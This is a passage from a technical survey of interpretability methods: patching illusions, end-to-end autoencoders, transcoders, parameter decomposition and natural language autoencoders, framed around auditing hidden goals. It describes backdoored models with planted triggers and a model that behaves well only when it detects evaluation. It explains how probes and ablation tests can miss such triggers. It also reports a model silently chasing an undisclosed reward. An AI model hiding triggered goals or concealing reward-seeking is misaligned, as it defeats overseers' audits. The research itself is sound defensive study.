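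Patching can produce the opposite error, crediting a direction that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden neurons. For an input $x$, their values are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second value plus the third, so it equals $x$. The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

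Suppose we run the network on 1 and on 5, giving activations of $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. If we copy the first two neurons in full from the second run into the first, the activation becomes $(5, 0, 1)$ and the output stays at 1. If we instead patch only along the direction halfway between those two neurons, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$, so the activation becomes $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. It then looks as if we have found where the network stores its input, even though the third neuron still has its old value of 1.

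The patch works by moving variation from the first neuron into the second, which never varies by itself. Makelov and colleagues call the second neuron's direction dormant, but they define the word differently than we do. Their dormant direction would change the output if something moved it, but there may be no input that does.

The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer. In one MLP layer, patching along the trained direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. Much of that direction has no effect on the layer's output, and patching along only the remaining part removed 13.5%. Patching the whole layer made the preference 8% stronger.

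A direction trained on the residual stream passed the same checks. Patching along it lowered the model's preference for the right name by 141%, so the model usually favoured the wrong name. The reduction was 128% after removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the name movers, and 124% when patching the whole activation.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, objected to the word "illusion". They tested the toy network's third neuron, which everyone agrees is genuine, by removing the ignored part of its direction. That direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, splits into $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which doesn't affect the output, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, which does. Patching with only the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction fails the test.

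The result depends on how we scale the remaining part. Wu and colleagues kept it at its reduced length, whereas the original experiments stretched it back to length one. Wu and colleagues say that stretching makes the problem worse, but in this toy network it restores the full output of 5 for both the genuine direction and the supposedly illusory one. Without stretching, the supposedly illusory direction gives 2.6, which is closer to the full effect than the genuine direction gets. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this network with either scaling.

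Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, compared with about 70% for the residual stream, and they regard the lower figure as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this job, so one can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer. They also concede that, in the toy network, rotating the hidden layer would make the illusory direction the genuine one. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream that bypasses it.

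*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) suggests a simpler check. It proves that the effects of patching an activation's perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the toy network, patching along $(1, 1, 0)$ adds 4 to the output, patching along $(1, -1, 0)$ subtracts 4, and patching the third neuron adds 4, for a total of 4. If the approximation holds in GPT-2's MLP layer, the rest of the activation must have pushed the output back by roughly 55 percentage points.

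Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS often selects such parts because its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. On movie reviews, a direction trained in Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Training the direction only to match the effect of replacing the input removed most of the excess across fourteen models.

Researchers can compare a trained direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. If the direction has a much larger effect, much of that effect probably comes from the training. But a whole-activation patch can also have little effect because the model has a second copy of the feature elsewhere. Tanyel and Ayvaz allow for this by also patching each region together with one other region of the same layer.

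### Models with planted conditional behaviour

Researchers study dormant behaviour by planting it in a model with a known trigger. They can then check whether anything inside the model reveals the behaviour when the trigger is absent.

Whether explaining more of the activations could reveal a goal that depends on a trigger is determined by how the model implements it. In the goal-and-trigger example, the goal is always present in the activations, so a fuller explanation could reveal it. A model could instead detect the trigger first and only then compute the features that produce the behaviour. On ordinary text, the activations would then contain neither the trigger nor those features, and explaining more of them could not reveal the behaviour, which would exist only in the weights.

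The best-known positive result comes from linear probes on the backdoored models of Hubinger and colleagues. Barez and colleagues note that the probes worked even though their training data included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. But the probes were distinguishing prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, so their success doesn't show that they could detect the behaviour from a prompt without the trigger.

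Probes can miss a planted behaviour even when the trigger is present. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a harmless trigger that switches its output from English to French. Language probes still classified the activations as English through the middle and later layers, so an overseer monitoring those layers for French would have had no warning of the switch.

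Some evidence suggests that the condition can be partly identified without being met. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model based on Llama-2-7B that produces hostile text after a fixed marker. The method's top-ranked group of prompts was closely related in meaning to the marker, although none set off the behaviour. In another model, with a planted trigger that bypasses its safety training, the method found the general type of prompt the trigger belonged to, again without setting off the bypass.

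An investigator could use such clues to search for the trigger, but they describe only the condition, not what the model does when it is met. Prompts that resemble a trigger also differ from ordinary text, and none of these three studies shows that anyone can read a planted behaviour from activations on unrelated inputs. Goals that arise during normal training may leave different traces from behaviours that researchers plant.

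### A definition of "inert"

Calling a feature inert means little unless we say which other components the researchers removed and which inputs they used. Let $D$ be the distribution of test inputs and $\mathcal{S}$ the collection of sets of other components that researchers ablate, including the empty set. Let $p_S(x)$ be the model's output distribution on input $x$ after they ablate the set $S$. A feature $f$ is inert on $D$, up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

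$$\max_{S \in \mathcal{S}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\text{KL}\left(p_S(x)\,\|\,p_{S \cup \{f\}}(x)\right)\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

This means that removing the feature makes almost no difference on average, whichever of the tested sets has already been removed. A report of such a result should also state what replaced the ablated values, because replacing them with zeros, averages or values from other runs can give different results. It should include the largest effect on any single input, because a large effect on a few inputs can barely change the average.

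In the first example, $a$ passes if researchers ablate it alone, but fails once $\mathcal{S}$ includes the set containing $b$. In the second example, $g$ passes for every $\mathcal{S}$ as long as $D$ contains no triggers.

Passing the test doesn't show that a feature is inert on inputs outside $D$, such as those containing a trigger that never occurs in $D$. If removing the feature changes the output on none of $n$ inputs drawn independently from $D$, we can be 95% confident that it matters on fewer than about $3/n$ of the inputs in $D$. With 30,000 inputs, that is one in 10,000, so a feature whose trigger occurs in $D$ once in a million inputs could still pass.

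The problem is worse if the model can tell that it is being tested. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves that, in that case, a finite set of behavioural tests can't distinguish an aligned model from one that behaves well only during tests. To show that such models are possible, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to comply when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation and to behave differently without them. Ablations provide more evidence than outputs alone, but if every input in $D$ looks like a test, they can't show what a feature does on inputs that don't.

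We can't infer that a feature is safe to ignore if researchers haven't tested removing it together with its backup. Finding that one feature has no effect also doesn't rule out a hidden goal, because the model might represent the goal in a feature that nobody has found, or compute it only after its trigger appears.

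## Methods that keep only what affects the output

Ablation and patching test a feature after someone has found it. Some researchers instead design the search so that training discards whatever doesn't affect the output. The simplest way to do this is to change what a sparse autoencoder is trained to match.

### End-to-end sparse autoencoders

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained autoencoders to match the model's output instead of its activations. They inserted the reconstruction at one layer, let the remaining layers run with their weights frozen, and adjusted the autoencoder to minimise

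$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \sum_i f_i(x),$$

where $y$ is the model's normal distribution over next tokens, $\hat{y}$ is the distribution with the reconstruction inserted, and $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Nothing in this loss compares the reconstruction with the activation. In the earlier two-direction example, where $a$ held 99% of the variance and only $b$ affected the answer, this autoencoder would learn $b$.

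But a reconstruction can produce the right output using neurons that the real network doesn't use to produce it. In the earlier example, the three hidden neurons have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second plus the third. The reconstruction $(0, x/2, 0)$ gives the right output, even though the second neuron is always 0 in the real network. The sparsity penalty is also lower for this reconstruction than for $(0, 0, x)$, because it needs only half the strength.

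Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too. The end-to-end loss rewards only behavioural faithfulness. Braun and colleagues anticipated the problem and trained a second version with an extra term,

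$$\frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\left\|\hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\right\|^2,$$

which penalises differences between the original activations $a^{(k)}$ and the altered ones $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ at every layer after the autoencoder's own layer $l$.

They compared three autoencoders at a middle layer of GPT-2 small that did similar damage to the model's predictions:

| What training matched | Latents active per token | Latents in use | Rise in loss (nats) |
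|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At equal sparsity, both end-to-end versions raised the loss by less than 45% of the amount that the standard autoencoder did. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the standard autoencoder more data or a larger dictionary did not noticeably narrow the gap. Much of what the standard autoencoder learned was therefore of little use for predicting the next token.

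The worry about routes was also justified. The version that matched only the output had much larger errors at every later layer, and retraining it from a different random start produced quite different latents. Evidently many dictionaries can give the same outputs, so most of them can't be the model's own. The extra term largely fixed both problems, and automated descriptions of the resulting latents were at least as accurate as those of standard latents.

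However, this fix partly gives up the aim of keeping only what affects the output. Later activations still contain information that no layer uses, so training an autoencoder to match them rewards it for keeping some of that information.

Later work made the method cheaper and raised doubts about where its advantage comes from. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained autoencoders on squared error as usual, then switched for the last 25 million tokens to

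$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\text{KL}\right),$$

resetting $\alpha$ on each batch so that the two terms had equal weight. This short final stage removed 20% to 50% of the rise in loss. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at three of four sparsity levels.

Karvonen also tried other small corrections, such as adding a linear adjustment after the encoder. Each gave much of the same improvement, but combining them added little. Even a very restricted, rank-two change to the autoencoder's weights gave more than half the benefit. So a good part of the end-to-end advantage may come from correcting one simple kind of error rather than finding latents that matter more to the model. Results on SAEBench were mixed. For example, autoencoders with a ReLU encoder got better at isolating concepts in single latents but worse at removing a misleading correlation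 from a classifier.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead keeps the autoencoder fixed and makes small changes to the model's weights so that the model works better with the autoencoder's reconstructions. This takes much less compute than end-to-end training, but the autoencoder then describes an altered model, which makes it awkward to use for auditing the original.

### Gradients and transcoders

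Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, kept squared error as the training loss but changed how a top-*k* autoencoder chooses its active latents. Instead of ranking them by their values $z_i$ alone, theirs keeps those with the largest

$$z_i + \beta\, z_i \left|d_i \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x)\right|,$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's direction and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's prediction loss. The second term estimates how much the loss would change if the latent were switched off. Its influence matters because, as Olmo and colleagues found, the effect of a push of fixed size can vary a thousandfold with its direction.

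At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the paper's autoencoders reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones and harmed predictions slightly less. The difference was larger in steering, where adding a latent's direction raised the probability of the tokens it pointed towards more than five times as much, on average, as with ordinary autoencoders, mainly because fewer latents had no effect.

The extra term gives no credit to redundant copies, however, because their gradients can be zero, as in the earlier two-copy network.

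*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one autoencoder on a component's inputs and another on its outputs. A penalty on the derivatives between their latents pushes each output latent to depend on only a few input latents. The aim is to make the computation sparse as well as the activations.

Transcoders model a computation too. Unlike the cross-layer version used for attribution graphs, the basic kind predicts the output of just one MLP from that MLP's input $x$, minimising

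$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\text{MLP}(x) - T(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\right],$$

where $T(x)$ is the transcoder's prediction. It can ignore anything in $x$ that the MLP doesn't read. But it has to reproduce everything the MLP writes, including information that no later layer uses. It therefore applies the use aim to the MLP's input and the reconstruction aim to its output.

Transcoders make it easy to trace how one latent influences another. Leaving aside what happens in the layers between them, the direct contribution of latent $j$ to a later latent $i$ is

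$$f_j(x)\,(d_j \cdot w_i),$$

where $d_j$ is the direction that latent $j$ writes and $w_i$ the direction that latent $i$ reads. The first factor depends on the input, while the second is fixed by the weights. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, used the fixed factors to describe latents without a dataset or a language model to explain them. Many of these links are interference between overlapping directions and mean nothing, so they kept only unusually strong ones and checked that the suggested tokens really activated the latent. This worked for latents that respond to particular tokens, but latents that depend on context need actual inputs.

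*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) treats a transcoder as a special case of parameter decomposition, which divides up a model's weights instead of its activations. But a transcoder's latents do not have to add up to the original weights. A transcoder is a new and usually much wider network, so it may compute the same outputs in a way the original could not.

### Splitting up the weights

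Parameter decomposition starts from the idea that a model doesn't need all its weights on any one input. Goodfire, the interpretability company that developed the latest version of the method, gives an example in its plain-language *Paper Summary*. If a model's weights encode that Paris is the capital of France, removing the weights that store this fact should do no harm on prompts that don't need it. If researchers can find pieces of the weights that each matter on only some inputs, those pieces are candidates for the model's mechanisms.

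In the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, each piece was as large as the whole model. The method used gradients to estimate which pieces mattered on each input, and researchers had to specify in advance how many mattered. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced these pieces with much smaller ones and judged their importance by removing random amounts of them. This version recovered the known mechanisms in several toy networks. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) then adapted it to transformers and found pieces of GPT-2 small that corresponded to concepts such as golf and basketball.

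Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, went on to decompose a whole small language model with a stricter method, adversarial parameter decomposition, which they abbreviate to VPD. It writes each weight matrix $W$ as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta.$$

Each term $u_c v_c^\top$ is a subcomponent, a matrix of rank one. Given an input $x$, it adds $(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$ to the matrix's output, so it reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. In the earlier network that approximated $x^2$, the output weights already form a single subcomponent that reads along (1, 2, 2), the direction that principal component analysis missed. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition. The matrix $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents don't account for.

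A second network, trained alongside the subcomponents, looks at the model's activations and predicts each subcomponent's causal importance at each token. This is a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged, and 1 means that the model needs all of it. To test the predictions, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

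$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays in full, while one with importance 0 can be present to any degree. $\Delta$ always has importance 0, so the output has to survive its removal too.

The decomposition should have four properties:

- Parameter faithfulness requires the pieces to add up to the model's weights. Including $\Delta$ guarantees this, and a penalty on the size of $\Delta$ makes the subcomponents do most of the work.
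- Minimality requires as few subcomponents as possible to be important on any one input.
- Mechanistic faithfulness requires every set of subcomponents that contains the important ones to produce the model's output.
- Simplicity requires each piece to involve as little computation as possible. Otherwise the whole model could count as a single piece.

Let $D(r)$ be the average KL divergence between the original model's output and the output with the masked weights. Let $F_c$ be the average of $g_c^{\,p}$ over the $N$ tokens in a batch, which is roughly how often subcomponent $c$ matters. The full loss is then

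$$\beta_1 \max_r D(r) + \beta_2\, \mathbb{E}_r D(r) + \beta_3 \sum_c F_c + \beta_4 \sum_c F_c \log_2(1 + N F_c) + \beta_5\, \overline{\Delta^2},$$

where $\overline{\Delta^2}$ is the mean squared entry of $\Delta$. The first two terms test mechanistic faithfulness under the worst masks and under random ones. The third rewards minimality, with $p$ falling from 2 to 0.4 during training so that the sum comes closer to counting the important subcomponents.

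The fourth term is there because a rank-one matrix can still do two unrelated jobs. If a subcomponent does one job on a quarter of tokens and the other on a different quarter, the third term does not favour splitting it. The fourth term does, because it penalises one subcomponent that matters on half the tokens more than two that each matter on a quarter.

### Why an adversary chooses the ablations

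Bushnaq and colleagues show that it isn't enough to check that the output stays the same when all the unimportant subcomponents are removed together. For every training text, we could invent a subcomponent that produces the right output on that text, and label it important there and nowhere else. With all the others removed, the outputs would match perfectly, but the result would be a lookup table that doesn't explain how the model works. Requiring the output to stay the same when any combination of the other subcomponents is present rules this out, because subcomponents made for other texts would interfere.

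The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents explains the model's output on one text and a second set explains it on another, the two sets together should still explain the output on both.

It also handles pieces that cancel each other, like the latents described earlier that made single ablations misleading. Removing both may not change the output, but removing only one does, so both must count as important. Counting both increases the minimality term, which pushes training away from creating such pairs.

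For redundant copies the rule is less satisfactory. Take the network that outputs 1 if either $a$ or $b$ is on, and suppose that one subcomponent reads $a$ and another reads $b$. When both features are on, the masked network outputs

$$y = \min(1,\ m_a + m_b).$$

If both subcomponents are labelled unimportant, removing both gives 0, so this labelling breaks the rule. But if only $a$ is labelled important, $m_a$ is always 1 and the output stays at 1 whatever happens to $b$. This labelling satisfies the rule, and the minimality term penalises it less than labelling both as important.

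The explanation can therefore leave out one copy, chosen arbitrarily. If someone removed $a$ to stop the behaviour, $b$ would still produce it. In this tiny network, a single subcomponent could avoid the problem by reading both features, but copies in different layers can't share a subcomponent because each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix.

The same network shows why random ablations aren't enough. If two copies are both labelled unimportant, their random masks, each between 0 and 1, add up to less than 1 half the time. The output then falls below 1, so training would soon detect the mistake. With ten copies, the masks add up to less than 1 only about once in 3.6 million draws, so training on random masks would almost never penalise labelling all ten as unimportant. An adversary that searches for the most damaging masks can set all ten to zero and get an output of 0. In practice,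 the adversary is an optimiser that adjusts the values $r_c$ by gradient ascent to make $D(r)$ as large as possible.

However, an unrestricted adversary would be too strict a test. Suppose 100 circuits that the model isn't using each add noise to some output, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1. The noise normally cancels, and random masks typically shift the output by only about 0.3. An adversary could shift it by 5 by removing all the negative contributions and keeping the positive ones. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want this to make those circuits count as important. When they evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same masks for every text in a batch, so it has to find flaws that recur across texts.

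An adversary can test a circuit only on inputs that occur in the training text. If a trigger is absent from that text, the weights that respond to it can have an importance of 0 on every input in it. Those weights are still in the decomposition, since the pieces add up to the model's weights, but nothing draws attention to them.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into activations and activations into logits, and divided the other 24 into 38,912 subcomponents. Only about 10,000 of these were used, and an average of 205 were important at any one token.

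The original model's loss was 2.71 nats. Removing $\Delta$ but keeping every subcomponent raised it to 2.72. Masking the unimportant subcomponents at random raised it to 2.84, and removing them entirely raised it to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The equivalent figure for OpenAI's largest GPT-4 autoencoder was 10%, with only one layer replaced, but such different models are hard to compare.

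The decomposition was much less robust to the adversary. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of searching for damaging masks and 25 nats after 160 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents strongly affect the output. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better training can improve robustness, but they don't know how much is enough.

In one of their case studies, the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 55% after the text "< u , v". A search for a small set of subcomponents that still predicts the bracket with everything else removed found 14, but that set failed completely when the adversary could bring other subcomponents back. For the shorter text "< u", a search for a set that could withstand an adversary kept 162. Many published circuits come from methods that don't include this test, so some may look simpler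 than the computation they describe.

#### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. VPD did less damage than standard transcoders at the same sparsity, under three ways of counting active parts. This was partly because VPD trains on the model's output, while standard transcoders train on each layer's activations. When the transcoders also trained on the output, VPD's advantage disappeared, and the best of them did less damage than VPD.

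Some of those transcoders, though, had been trained together, with each one reading activations that already contained the errors of those before it. Under these conditions, the best of them raised the loss by 0.32 nats. When given the original model's correct activations, which should have made the task easier, transcoders trained this way raised the loss by 1.6 to 2.2 nats. They had learned to compensate for one another's errors rather than to reproduce what each MLP does. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 nats in every arrangement tested. This is the best evidence here that testing many ablations keeps an explanation closer to the model's own computation than matching its output alone does.

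VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from the figure above). The number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. In one comparison, 57% of the latents in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, versus 2.7% for VPD.

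The subcomponents are not very reproducible, however. Between training runs from different random starts, the closest matches had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, for both the directions they read and the directions they write. Transcoders trained on activations scored 0.81, and single-layer transcoders trained on the output scored 0.44. As with end-to-end autoencoders, training on the output seems to allow more than one acceptable solution. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same model may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, an investigator shouldn't treat the subcomponents from one run as definitive.

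In a test of whether the subcomponents make sense to people, a language model had to pick out the one text on which a subcomponent wasn't important from several on which it was. Once importances below 0.1 were ignored, subcomponents did about as well as standard transcoder latents and better than latents trained on the output.

#### Editing the model by hand

If a subcomponent is a mechanism, changing it should change the model in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues found one that was active on the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but largely inactive on colons elsewhere. Without any training, they replaced the direction it writes with one that raises the logit for "o", so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces.

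Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with low-rank adapters, which are small changes to the same matrix, trained to do the same job while disturbing other predictions as little as possible. Adapters trained on 10 examples disturbed predictions on nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed those on unrelated text more. Adapters trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the hand edit. The researchers say they chose this task because the model had several subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The result therefore shows that a clean edit is possible, but not that most behaviours would be as easy to change.

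### Circuits that are always active, and larger models

In online discussion of the method, one reader objected that it seems to rely on each piece mattering on only a few tokens, while the circuits most worth finding might be active much more often. For example, circuits behind deception could be active rarely while a model learns from ordinary text, but often after later training if they had come to drive its behaviour.

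One of the developers replied that the method can find mechanisms in constant use. In the second layer of their model, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent make several attention heads attend to recent tokens. The query subcomponent is important on 97% of tokens and the key subcomponent on nearly 100%. The developer conceded that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if they were all active on every token. In theory, it should separate circuits that are active often but not always, because doing so lowers the training loss. The developer didn't know whether it could do this in practice.

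The reply shows that constant use doesn't make a mechanism invisible, but the concession matters for audits. When two circuits in the same matrix are both needed on every token, neither the minimality term nor the frequency term favors separating them. A goal that influenced everything a model wrote could therefore be mixed with other mechanisms that are always active.

The other main objection is scale, since 67 million parameters is tiny by current standards. The developers acknowledge this but consider the approach more or less ready for models that people care about. In the first outside test on larger models, Cao and colleagues applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. On Gemma-2-2B, a language model asked to pick the odd text out was right only 20% of the time, no better than guessing. Cao and colleagues' own method scored 62%,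 and its pieces overlapped far less in the tokens they were active on.

Cao and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and VPD has several settings that need careful tuning, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. But they also identify a plausible cause. In a deep model, the final output is a weak and indirect guide to what one matrix in the middle should be doing. Their method instead minimises

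$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|y - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2\right],$$

where $y$ is now the matrix's own output, $h$ is the residual stream, and the same few active latents have to rebuild both. Adding just the first of these terms to VPD made its pieces easier to interpret. Both terms reward reconstruction, whether or not later layers use what the pieces rebuild.

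## Methods that put the whole activation into words

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and parameter decomposition all break a model into parts that someone then has to interpret. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, then tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). It is the leading current example of the reconstruction aim, because training rewards text that helps restore the activation, whether or not later layers use the restored information.

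With an NLA, as with sparse autoencoders, researchers don't have to decide beforehand what to look for. With activation oracles, a related tool, the user asks a question about an activation, and the question itself can suggest an answer. An NLA gets no question, so anything unexpected in its text is stronger evidence about the activation.

### How the round trip works

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, gets a fixed prompt to describe an activation, with the activation inserted in place of one token's vector. It generates a text $z$, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call an explanation. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It takes the explanation as input, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns its activation at the last token into an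 estimate of the original activation.

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(h)}\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2,$$

where $h$ is an activation scaled to length one, AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. The usual score is variance explained, which is as poor a guide to behaviour here as it is for sparse autoencoders.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because gradients can't pass through a choice of words. It writes several explanations of the same activation, and training raises the probability of those that led to better reconstructions.

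This loss doesn't require readable English, and in some early experiments the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this partly with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that break off at random points and writes a short summary of the information a language model would need to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After the warm start alone, the reconstruction usually explains 30% to 40% of the variance. But the summaries are guesses, since Claude sees only the text and not the activation.

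The other safeguard is a penalty during reinforcement learning. Leaving aside some adjustments to the reward, the verbalizer maximises

$$-\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2 - \beta\,\text{KL}\left(\text{AV}\,\|\,\text{AV}_0\right),$$

where $\text{AV}_0$ is the verbalizer as it was after the warm start. The second term makes it costly to drift away from the style of Claude's summaries, and $\beta$ sets how costly.

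By the end of training, the NLAs for three Claude models explained 60% to 80% of the variance. The method takes a lot of compute. Training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B, an open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Reading a single activation takes about 500 tokens of text, so researchers can't apply the method to every token of a long transcript.

### More informative, but not more truthful

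Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the explanations on five tasks where they knew what the activation should contain. Scores rose along with variance explained for all three Claude models, though some gains were small. On a classification task, for example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the results show that NLAs improve with training but not that they reveal anything beyond what is in the text.

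Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and used a stricter test. They paired closely related texts that call for different answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They then asked a judge model who lent the book, giving it either the right explanation or the one for the paired text. After the warm start, the right explanation typically made the correct answer two to three times as likely as the other one did. After a few hundred updates, the ratio was between 3 and 11. Reconstruction training therefore adds specific information beyond the general topic.

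The explanations also seem to convey information mainly through their ordinary meaning. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French, variance explained fell only slightly. It should have fallen much more if the two models had been relying on a secret code.

However, many of the claims in these explanations are false. An explanation of a line of verse about a carrot quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims, which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims were more reliable when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens, and claims about a text's theme were more reliable than names or quotations. With a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage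 did not mention. The researchers therefore advise reading explanations for their themes.

Lek and colleagues got a worse result. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the text either contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. In their own three NLAs, the range was 78% to 84%, and unsupported material increased during training. Variance explained correlated at 0.78 to 0.96 with an index that combined unsupported claims and writing defects.

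The two studies used different models and different judges, which may explain why the rate stayed flat in one and rose in the other. Lek and colleagues' measure can also count a correct statement about what the model predicts next as unsupported if the text doesn't imply it. But neither study found that better reconstruction made the explanations more truthful.

### Testing whether the model uses what the text describes

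Even a true explanation may describe information that the model does not use, as Munigety (2026) points out in *From Correlation to Cause*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this in a few cases by editing explanations and turning the edits into changes to the model.

In one case, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model at the line break with the difference between the results.

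When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". The steering worked about half the time. The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", and some of the lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

The edited text contains the word "mouse", so the change might have made that word more likely without altering a plan. Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited explanation had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. The layer an NLA reads may therefore contain a plan that the model mostly acts on elsewhere.

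Another experiment avoided the problem with "mouse". A system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the explanations, replacing only "rewarded" with "penalized", and steered with the resulting difference at one token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The edit could not have worked just by promoting a particular answer, because it changed only the word for reward.

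This is good evidence that information about the reward affected the model's choice. But the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and it didn't appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the behaviour reveals a belief, which Šekrst and Geld (2026) question in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would if it were told in the prompt that even numbers were penalised. A belief, a representation of the instructions and a tendency towards certain answers could all respond to the steering in the same way.

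In a third case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on that earlier result. The researchers checked this account with a separate method, an attribution graph, which supported it. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and the final answer depended more on them than on the tool's output.

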